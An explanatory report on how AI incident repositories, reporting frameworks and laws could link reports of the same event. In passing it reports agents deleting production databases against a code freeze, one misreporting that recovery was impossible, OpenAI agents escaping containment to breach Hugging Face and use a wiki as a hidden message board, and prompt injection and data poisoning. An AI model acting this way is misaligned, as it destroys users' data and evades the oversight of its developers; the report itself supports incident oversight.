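Most forms lack fixed fields for version and access channel, which is a bigger obstacle to same-cause matches. A person may reach the same Claude model through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Anthropic cannot tell which records to search from a complaint that names only "Claude". Only Google and CERT/CC ask whether the reporter has already made the problem public or is about to, so most recipients are not alerted that another account of it may exist.

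### FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to deal with these problems. It first asks three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers yes to the last question, the system ends the normal process and directs them to the proper authorities, because even holding the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, it uses the first two answers to classify the report as a real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard, so people from different professions can report the same flaw without having to choose a term for it.

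The form then requires six things: the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, a time stamp and an identifier for the reporter. Contact details became optional after experts objected that they would deter anonymous reports. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields. One optional field is a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs. This is probably the most useful field for establishing that two reports describe the same event, but many users won't know where to find the identifier.

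FLARE-AI turns the answers into a JSON-LD file, in which every item has a label that a program can read and can point to a web address that identifies it. In the paper's sample report, the affected system points to OpenAI's documentation page for the model. Two reports that give the same address are easy to compare, even if one person wrote "ChatGPT" and the other "GPT-3.5". But a well-formatted report can still leave the exact release unclear, as the sample's version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", a name that covered several releases.

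Each file also has its own identifier. If a developer, a security agency and AIID all keep that identifier, they can tell they have received the same report. But two people who independently encounter the same flaw will produce two identifiers. Security researchers warned the team that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested comparing reports by meaning instead of looking for exact copies.

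FLARE-AI is designed to route reports automatically. It suggests recipients based on a report's content, such as the developer of the model named in it, a security coordinator and an incident database, and the reporter chooses among them. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the public demo on 1 July, when much of this was unfinished. People could complete the form, download the file and get a list of suggested recipients, but only a few organisations that had agreed to take reports received them. The FLARE-AI paper describes the connections to CERT/CC, AVID and others mostly in the present tense, so the announcement is the better guide to what works. Whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up repairs has yet to be measured.

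FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, so reporters stay in control and attackers have no archive of unrepaired flaws to steal. But this also means that if the clinic and the online shop from the earlier example both used FLARE-AI, nobody running it would see that their reports named the same model. The developer might notice the match if both chose to send it a copy.

### AIID and AIAAIC, field by field

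Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both AIID and AIAAIC to learn their procedures, then compared their public data as of May 2024 (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025). Both repositories had six fields in common: identifier, title, description, date, deployer and developer. Only AIID recorded the harmed parties. AIAAIC had twelve fields that AIID lacked, including country, sector, system name and purpose.

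Of the six shared fields, only the date and the two company names can be compared exactly, because each database issues its own identifiers and its contributors write their own titles and descriptions. Company names alone are too common to identify an incident, since Tesla was the deployer in 39 AIID incidents by then and Facebook in 36. A date and a company together would narrow the search to a handful of candidates, provided the dates in both databases referred to the same thing.

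Agarwal and Nene's other paper proposes a common schema with 30 fields, four of which hold the submitter's details and are not public. Of the 26 public fields, they found five in both databases and six in neither. The shared total is one lower than before because this paper treats AIAAIC as having no summary field. The six fields missing from both were the application's version, the severity and cause of the incident, and separate fields for property, psychological and human rights harms. AIID's records have since started listing the AI systems thought to be involved, which narrows the gap a little.

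The version field is the most useful addition for matching, but it describes the application rather than the underlying model. The travel agency would enter the release number of its booking assistant, the clinic would enter a different one, and neither entry would record the model update behind both failures. A separate field for the underlying model would fix this. The cause field should include a date and the name of whoever reached the conclusion, because explanations can change. Anthropic, for example, revised its explanation of its July incidents within two months.

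The same paper adds a taxonomy for telecoms, energy and similar infrastructure, with categories such as "core network" and "IoT components". These would help a grid operator find similar failures but would be of little use to a clinic, so a schema meant for all sectors probably has to leave such detail to each one.

### One incident in three repositories

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

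The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* and the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) are separate records of the same event. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* builds on the AI Incident Database's record and adds the fields it lists for every incident.

| Field | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker | Can a computer join on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
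| Number | 1152 | Its own | From AIID | AIID to MIT only |
| Date | 18 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | From AIID | Only with a margin of a few days |
| Developer | Replit, plus five kinds of system | Replit, in the summary | From AIID | Yes, after extracting the name |
| Harmed party | SaaStr, its founder Jason Lemkin and two groups of users | SaaStr and Lemkin, in the summary | From AIID | Yes, after extracting the names |
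| Underlying model | Not in the description | Not in the summary | Not among the added fields | No |
| Harm | Significant data loss, delayed recovery | Permanent data loss | Severity scores in 10 categories | No |
| Sources | Five news reports | News articles | AIID's reports | Yes, where both cite the same article |

The two dates differ by a day, so a program that required identical dates would miss the match. Allowing a day either side would leave roughly 90 candidates, because the OECD's monitor adds about 30 entries a day. The name "Replit" would probably narrow those to one. The program would have to compare developer names one by one rather than the whole field, because AI Incident Database editors listed "Enterprise AI systems" and "vibe coding platform" as developers alongside Replit.

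The records also differ on whether the data loss was permanent. The OECD's AI-generated explanation refers to permanent data loss. According to AIID, the agent wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the earlier state, which delayed recovery. Anyone who joins these records should keep both statements and note where each came from.

Web addresses of news articles may be the best key for joining entries, although neither repository collects them for this purpose. AIID files Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) as Report 5577 under Incident 1152. If the OECD's entry includes the same article, a program can match the two entries exactly, even if their titles and dates differ. The match fails if one repository links to a reprint, which has a different address, and an article that covers several incidents would join unrelated events. In August 2024, Ledford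 found that the OECD's bulk download left out the articles, so anyone who wanted them had to use the website's search page.

None of these keys would find similar incidents elsewhere. An AIID editor linked two by hand, adding a note to Incident 1152 that points to Incident 1178, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files. In April 2026 an agent running in Cursor deleted the production database and backups of a rental software company. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names the model, Claude Opus 4.6, but only in the text of the summary. A person who has read about all three events can see that they look like a same-pattern match, but a program would have to compare the descriptions.

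### What the press leaves out

AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor depend heavily on journalists. In Agarwal and Nene's figures for May 2024, the eight outlets that supplied the most reports to AIID were all American or British, led by the Guardian with 143 reports. The United States accounted for 46.9% of AIAAIC's incidents and India for 2.3%. Four named people had submitted about half of everything in AIID.

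A single editor's searches can change which incidents a repository records. When reports of AI-generated videos appeared around Kosovo's election, AIID editor Atherton searched the local press and worked backwards through earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents that AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. He had also searched news sources across the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for missed incidents in the previous quarter. These searches improve the database but make its trends harder to interpret. Many other countries presumably have similar incidents that no one who reads the local language has looked for yet.

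Searching backwards also affects the dates in the same batch, which includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and at least three entries with no incident date. A program that joins entries by date would have to skip the undated ones or match them on names alone.

The repositories also lack incidents that make dull stories. Newspapers are unlikely to report that a clinic's AI assistant cancelled some appointments, and the clinic may not want them to. Even a well-covered incident reaches the repositories without much of the evidence needed to match it. Reporters want to know who was hurt and which famous company was involved. They rarely have an account name, a log entry or an exact model version, and most readers aren't interested in those details.

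The wording of articles about an incident affects who can find it later. AIID had no filter for incidents that affected workers, so Ledford searched the articles for words such as "hiring" and "compensation" and then read the results. All six incidents that contained "scheduling" were about labour, but only 11 of the 33 that contained "compensation" were.

### Would two people choose the same labels?

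The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) provides the best recent measurement of how consistently reviewers classify AI incidents, but it covers only 10 AIID incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified them using the same reports and instructions. The researchers scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The reviewers scored 0.31 on severity of harm, usually interpreted as "fair" agreement, and 0.56 on risk level under the EU AI Act, or "moderate" agreement.

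The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a joint answer for each incident. The researchers compared eight AI models' answers with these joint answers. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models agreed with the joint answers at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. Four of the eight did worse than chance when classifying incidents under the EU AI Act. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to study the errors and suggest clearer instructions. With these instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human level of agreement on all five taxonomies.

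This result is encouraging but somewhat too favourable, because the team wrote the new instructions after seeing the errors on the same 10 incidents. It plans to set some incidents aside in future. The comparison also favours the models, because two people who negotiate a joint answer will usually each be closer to it than they were to each other. A fairer test would measure how well each reviewer's first answers matched the joint ones.

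The human scores matter more for joining repositories. These reviewers disagreed about severity after reading identical reports, and editors at different repositories would probably agree less because they read different articles and use different definitions. Severity is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject a match. Using one model and one taxonomy to classify every repository's source articles looks more promising for same-pattern matches, because the model would tend to make the same mistakes everywhere. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on repeated runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

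### Why the totals can't be added

Adding the repositories' totals would count some incidents at least twice. The MIT tracker's 1,600 incidents all come from AIID. AIAAIC also contributes to AIID and had submitted 25 of its incidents by May 2024. The OECD's monitor draws on many of the same newspapers as AIID's contributors, and Incident 1152 is unlikely to be the only incident that appears in both.

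The repositories also differ in what they count. Between mid-September and early December 2026, the OECD monitor's total grew by about 33 entries a day. At that rate, it adds more entries in five days than AIID added in three months. Most of the difference must come from what each one accepts, since the monitor can include a minister's speech, while AIID requires an alleged harm or near harm.

Ledford found 600 incidents affecting workers in the OECD's monitor and 57 in AIID. The ratio reveals almost nothing about either repository's coverage because he selected the two sets differently. The 600 were American incidents from January 2023 onwards that software had tagged, and 35% of them were future threats. He chose the 57 by hand from AIID's whole history and excluded harms that had not yet happened.

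Trends from different repositories are also hard to combine. Reports of AI incidents in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME, while incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true because AI news has grown so much. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sensibly treats the monitor's data as a record of media attention and tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes.

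Even one repository's total can change unexpectedly. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that AIID keeps revising its figures for past years. The OECD monitor's total fell by nearly 600, from about 17,629 when its newest entry was dated 14 September 2026 to about 17,048 when its newest was dated 16 September, possibly because the OECD is reclassifying its older records with its current method. A researcher who had linked another database to one of the missing entries would need to know whether the OECD had deleted it or merged it into another.

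## What would official reporting frameworks make comparable?

The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that governments and repositories could collect the same facts about AI incidents. Two standards bodies have since built on it. The EU and three US states have also passed laws on who must report an incident, to whom and by when. If everyone adopted the OECD's framework, descriptions of harm would become much easier to compare. It would still be difficult to tell when two reports describe the same event, because the facts that help most with this are optional in the framework.

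### From 88 criteria to 29

Perset and colleagues started from four existing sets of criteria: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and the OECD's own incident monitor. These supplied 88 candidate criteria. The team included in the framework the ten that appeared in at least three sets, such as the country and the people affected. They then chose another 19 to fill gaps, such as details of the person submitting the report.

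| Group | Candidates | Kept | Mandatory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, description, AI system's role, submitter, supporting material |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | None |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | None |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | None |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | None |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | None |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | None |

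Choosing criteria by how often they recur favours information that people already record. Two of the four sets draw on press reports and another on recall notices, so the technical details of a single AI session were unlikely to recur. The criteria on data and models shrank from 25 to four, and none of the four is a field for the model's name.

Four of the 29 criteria could help identify an incident: the date it first occurred, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisations that developed or deployed it. All four are optional. Among the mandatory criteria, only the supporting material has much chance of producing an exact match, and only if both reports link to the same document. The framework has no criterion for an incident number.

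Anyone may report, and a person refused a loan may not know whose AI system was involved, let alone its version, which is a good reason to keep the identifying facts optional. But a mandatory question that accepts "not known" would let that person report and still put pressure on companies, which usually do know, to answer. Perset and colleagues leave authorities free to make more criteria mandatory, so a regulator could do this within the framework.

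### One event on two forms

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example and the developer of its model both report the same cancelled appointment. The clinic still suspects a calendar fault or a mistake by the receptionist. The developer has found the model call in its logs but knows nothing about the patient.

| Criterion | Clinic's answer | Developer's answer | Would it link the reports? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
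| Title (mandatory) | Calendar error cancels appointment | Model acts without instruction after update | No |
| AI system's role (mandatory) | Human error | Direct cause | No |
| Submitter (mandatory) | User of the system | Developer or provider | No |
| Supporting material (mandatory) | Screenshot of the calendar | Extract from a log | No |
| Severity (mandatory) | Incident | Hazard | No |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Physical, because treatment was delayed | Economic | No |
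| Date | Thursday, when the patient arrived | Tuesday, when the model made the call | Only with a margin |
| Country | The clinic's | The clinic's | Weakly |
| System name and version | Booking assistant 4.2 | The model, Monday's update | No |
| Organisations | The clinic | The developer | Only if each names the other |

Both parties answered honestly, but no mandatory answer connects their reports. The remaining mandatory criterion, the description, would help only if someone read both descriptions and guessed that they referred to the same incident. The clinic also had to call itself a "user" because the menu of submitters has no separate option for a deployer, so sorting reports by role would group the clinic's IT department with patients and receptionists.

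Two additions would fix most of this. The underlying model's version would make it possible to group the clinic's report with those of the travel agency and the shop, and a request number or exact time would link it to the developer's log entry. Either party could write these details under "additional information", but few people will think to, and those who do will write them in different ways.

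The framework is more useful for same-pattern matches. It takes its industry categories from a United Nations classification that statisticians already use, so two clinics in different countries should choose the same code. Menus for the system's task, its autonomy and the business function would also let a regulator count, for example, failures of highly autonomous systems in customer service. Reviewers in the MIT test agreed poorly on severity, which suggests that organisations would rate it differently even from the same menu.

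The OECD's own monitor shows the same difficulty in a real case. Its first entry on the Hugging Face intrusion, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), is dated 21 July and states that no customer data was stolen. An entry from a week later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), mentions data exfiltration and adds four more platforms. The titles, summaries and dates all differ. A person can see that the entries overlap, but would still have to decide whether the other four platforms belong to the same incident.

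### What the standards bodies have added

ETSI, a European standards body, published two specifications in March 2026. The first, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes a shared directory of incident repositories, technical specifications and similar resources. Each entry gives a resource's type, name, address and contact. Anyone can host a copy of the directory and add to it, an arrangement ETSI borrowed from a decentralised scheme for numbering software vulnerabilities. The directory would help an investigator find relevant repositories, but not compare the incidents recorded in them.

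The second specification, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), turns the OECD's 29 criteria into a machine-readable record and adds one field, for the format version. The same seven criteria are mandatory. The specification fixes the date format and time zone, which makes matching slightly easier, but the date field still holds only a day. The system's name and version remain free text. Part 1 defines an identifier that "uniquely identifies an AI Incident", but neither part gives the record a field for it.

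The published format also needs correcting before anyone can use it. Missing commas and other errors in its code would stop a program from reading it, and the web address for the schema is a placeholder. The severity menu lists "incident" twice and omits the OECD's top category, "disaster". The task menu omits content generation, which is what a deepfake tool does. These mistakes are easy to fix, but two developers who each fixed them privately could end up with incompatible versions. ETSI plans a third part for security incidents.

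The international standard is further off. The OECD asked ISO and IEC to take on its framework in spring 2025, and the project began that July. ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* lists the project at an early stage, with a draft from a working group. According to Garris, the project's editor, the standard still has to go through a committee draft and two further drafts before publication. The working draft has seven more elements than the OECD's framework and groups its elements into five categories, the largest covering the incident and its harm.

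Garris's team has compared the draft with reporting schemes for software vulnerabilities, medical devices and consumer products, and with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. This comparison may be the draft's most useful feature, because a hospital that already files a medical device report could reuse its answers, and a regulator could see which questions on different forms correspond. The draft also has to stay compatible with the OECD's framework, so existing records should remain usable.

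Neither standard would establish what caused an incident. *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the original ISO proposal as released for comment by the British standards body BSI, leaves proof of a causal link to the appropriate authority. If ten reports tick "direct cause" and name the same system, that is a reason to investigate, but the reports record opinions and do not yet establish that the incidents had the same cause.

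### Who must report, to whom and by when

Legal duties determine which reports exist to be matched. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that score people for credit, and another for general-purpose models powerful enough to pose what it calls "systemic risk". The US state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test.

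| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, to the national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Originally due to apply from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
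| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
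| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer, to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

Both EU duties concern serious incidents, which the Act limits to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, which ETSI reproduces, the reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it has already found a likely causal link, and it may send an incomplete report first. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause.

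The European Commission announced in September 2025 that Article 73 of the EU AI Act would apply from August 2026. Two months later it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so the original date does not reliably show whether a particular provider has to report yet. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early detection of "potentially harmful patterns" as one purpose of the reporting duty, and the Commission wants its reporting template to align with the OECD's framework.

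Several features of Article 73 will still keep related incidents apart. Medical devices and some other regulated products fall under their own reporting laws, so under the AI Act their makers report only breaches of fundamental rights. An injury from a diagnostic tool would go into a different register from an injury caused by the same model in another product. The draft guidance would also limit causation to cases where people used the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, according to DLA Piper (2025). It does count indirect harm, such as a bank refusing a loan because an AI system wrongly rated the applicant unreliable.

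Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. This could help with matching, because it creates two records of one event and a message connecting them. But the message may never reach the developer of the underlying model, because the provider of a high-risk system is often a different company. The clinic, the travel agency and the shop would probably have had nothing to report, because booking and refund assistants are unlikely to count as high-risk and none of the harm was serious as the Act defines it.

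The Commission has issued a separate template for general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code of practice has the list of report contents most useful to an investigator. Signatories give the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, a root cause analysis and related patterns from their monitoring, which can include near misses. The code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not name.

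The state laws require far less. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), from the legal research institute LawAI, describes the required contents as little more than the date and a brief summary. A developer could comply fully in all three states without giving any of them a model version to compare.

### Did the Hugging Face intrusion qualify?

California officials said that the intrusion did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Arnold and Llerena's July analysis explains how the case could fall outside the law. All three states use the same four categories of "critical safety incident", and three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The intrusion caused none of these harms.

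The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion might satisfy the first two conditions. The test measured hacking skill rather than deception, but nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had hidden what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena considered the catastrophe condition the hardest to meet. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout up to the end of November had clearly met the standard.

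In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, points out that one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. Its sale there may bring only part of the incident under the Act, because most of the agents' activity came from the unreleased research model.

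The harm is also in dispute. Fischer and Presta doubt that the intrusion fits any of the Act's four kinds of serious harm. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance does not bind the courts. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that reporting was required, since a company may report out of caution.

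The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about their summer incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises an article by the broadcaster Euronews. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation that will test whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

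The AI Office learned of other events involving OpenAI's agents without a formal report. Independent researchers revealed in September that the agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The researchers claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no incident report about RubyGems or about the German-language wiki that its agents had used as a message board.

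Only the July intrusion, the last of these three events, led to a formal report. A regulator with reports of all three could have asked whether the same training run, account or model linked them. The AI Office can still ask this, but it first had to learn of the RubyGems episode without a formal report.

### Reporting before the facts are clear

Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the state laws is that a developer often can't know whether an incident involved deception, loss of control or increased risk until someone has investigated it. A law that requires a report only once these are established will miss many of the incidents that most need investigation. Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient grounds for a report, and add unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields and security failures.

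Events after July support them. Wijk and colleagues' evidence of falsified tool results, which may bear on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, emerged only in August. California's deadline is 15 days from discovery, so a developer deciding in good faith by then could easily have concluded that it had no evidence of deception.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds that waiting for confirmed harm makes this worse. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon, or discover that someone has stolen its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but any injury will happen elsewhere, and the developer can be left waiting for confirmation that nobody will send. GovAI goes further than Arnold and Llerena by recommending mandatory reports of near misses, including those in training and internal use.

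The most serious objection to broad triggers is the Frontier Model Forum's concern that trivial reports would bury useful ones. A small state office would learn very little from separate written accounts of the tens of thousands of cases that OpenAI and Anthropic had under review.

But this objection is much stronger against long reports than against short, structured ones. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first, with a fuller account once the company has dealt with the incident or if officials ask for it. They would also let companies aggregate and anonymise some reports. A program could group 10,000 notices by model version, date and type of failure, and staff could then read the groups. If the notices contained only a date and a free-text summary, as the state laws allow, the Forum's objection would probably hold. Legislators therefore need to decide what a report contains and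 when one must be filed together, but so far they have argued mostly about the threshold for filing.

Among other things, Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to say whether it had seen similar incidents before. It had, in May and June, but this became public only because OpenAI chose to publish it. A standard question about earlier incidents would take a developer little effort to answer, and it would make someone search the company's records before filing.

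### Can authorities pass reports to one another?

In the EU, serious incident reports should all reach the Commission. Article 73 requires national authorities to notify it immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, and the AI Office, which receives reports about general-purpose models, is part of the Commission. The Commission could therefore hold a report from a hospital system's provider in Spain, one from an employer in Poland and one from the developer of the underlying model. Of these laws, the EU's offers the best prospect for official matching, but neither reporting rule requires the reports to share an incident number or to name the model in the same way.

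Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information such as trade secrets, but its fifth paragraph allows the Commission and member states to share such information with foreign regulators once they have agreed confidentiality arrangements. Arnold and Llerena see this sharing as a way for the United States to learn from reports that its own laws don't require. In the Hugging Face case, for example, the AI Office received a notification about an American company's attack on another company, while California had no right to one.

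California's SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies. Some state laws put tighter limits on sharing developers' assessments of how they use their own unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena criticise these limits because the assessments may contain early signs of deception or dangerous capabilities, and a state agency will rarely have the staff or authority to act on them. A federal analyst with an incident report but no assessment might not learn that the developer had seen the same behaviour months earlier.

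Permission to share is of little use if nobody knows whom to contact. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Adding a list of named contacts would be a small change to any of these laws. ETSI's directory already has a contact field, but it identifies whoever maintains a repository rather than an official on duty.

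### Which incidents should cross borders?

If authorities can exchange reports, they also need a way to decide which ones deserve another country's attention. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order:

1. Did AI contribute to the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with mass-casualty weapons, theft of model weights or loss of developer control? If so, it escalates at once, even without harm.
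4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it?
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert or discards it. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably be escalated at the third step, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The same case failed California's test because nobody was hurt. The tests differ because Gomez and colleagues modelled theirs on the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

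The fourth criterion bears most directly on matching. The EU's financial resilience law, DORA, already makes banks combine incidents that share a root cause when they judge severity. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a working equivalent. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the gap with xAI's Grok, which generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. One image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while all of them together might score four or five.

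The proposal allows three kinds of shared cause: technical, capability and contextual. A technical cause, such as a faulty model version, would make a same-cause match. The other two seem closer to same-pattern matches, because unrelated models can have the same dangerous capability or fail in the same setting. Combining the three kinds makes sense for an alert but would be risky for assigning blame, so a record should state which kind the assessor meant.

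Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents, of which five escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The trial is useful for finding weak points, but it can't establish how often the criteria would miss a serious incident or raise a false alarm, because the team chose the incidents and made the judgements itself. The severity scores are also less reliable than they appear. The Grok case escalated once the team had combined the images, but the paper reports that the case reached only level three in each category when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions.

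Even among the ten cases, two overlap. One is a cluster of four entries in the AI Incident Database on Russian influence operations. The other is a Russian network that planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data, and its entry is one of those four. Including the network in both cases may be reasonable, because it can be both part of a campaign and a separate problem. But an authority counting escalations would count the network twice unless someone had recorded the link.

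Any scheme built on developers' reports could also miss incidents like the influence operations. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors identified the cluster, and Gomez and colleagues conclude that access to every AI company's records would not have been enough to find it. An official exchange would need a way to accept evidence from outsiders, and the OECD's open form suits this better than the laws that take reports only from companies.

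Some harms have no single event to report. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000. These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined. Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers first agree on definitions, then monitor continuously and report abnormal increases, much as banks do with fraud. With common definitions, a regulator could at least tell whether a rise at one company was also happening at the others.

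## Can cybersecurity's sharing formats carry AI incidents?

Security teams already exchange records of attacks in formats that programs at different companies can read. Those formats could carry most AI incidents if someone added fields for the model, its instructions and its permissions. They suit attacks on AI systems better than accidents such as the clinic's cancelled appointment, because an accident has no attacker to describe and usually nothing distinctive for other organisations to search for.

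### What each part does

Organisations defend themselves by sharing threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods. They use several standards, catalogues and tools to do this, each with its own role, so the names are easy to confuse.

| Name | Job | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) | Format for the records | A record of a malicious web page |
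| TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) | Carries STIX records between organisations | A bank's server fetches new records every hour |
| MISP | Software in which a community stores, compares and shares records | A group of hospitals keeps a common collection |
| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | Gives one vulnerability one number | CVE-2025-32711 |
| CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) | Lists kinds of weakness | Prompt injection |
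| ATT&CK | Lists attackers' techniques against computer systems | Stealing passwords |
| MITRE ATLAS | Does the same for attacks on AI systems | Poisoning training data |
| Traffic Light Protocol | Labels that limit onward sharing | Red, for the named recipients only |

The standards body OASIS publishes STIX and TAXII, and the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) ranks them among the most mature ways to exchange security information. A STIX record is a set of linked objects. Some hold facts, such as a web address or a file's hash (a short code computed from its contents). Others hold conclusions, such as an indicator, which pairs a pattern to look for with the claim that it signals malicious activity. Relationship objects connect the others, for example a file to the group that wrote it. Every object has its own identifier, so another organisation can refer to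 it exactly.

MISP comes closest to automatic matching, because it links any two records that contain the same value, such as an address that two members entered separately. The Traffic Light Protocol is only an agreement between people, so a recipient who ignores the label can still forward the record.

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, shows how the catalogues differ. A researcher submitted a CWE entry for the general weakness in June 2024 (CIRCL, 2024). EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, exploited a specific defect, CVE-2025-32711. If two companies both cite this CVE number, they mean the same defect, which is good evidence for a same-cause match. If they share only the CWE entry or an ATLAS technique, they have the same kind of problem, which supports a same-pattern match at most.

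### "We saw this too"

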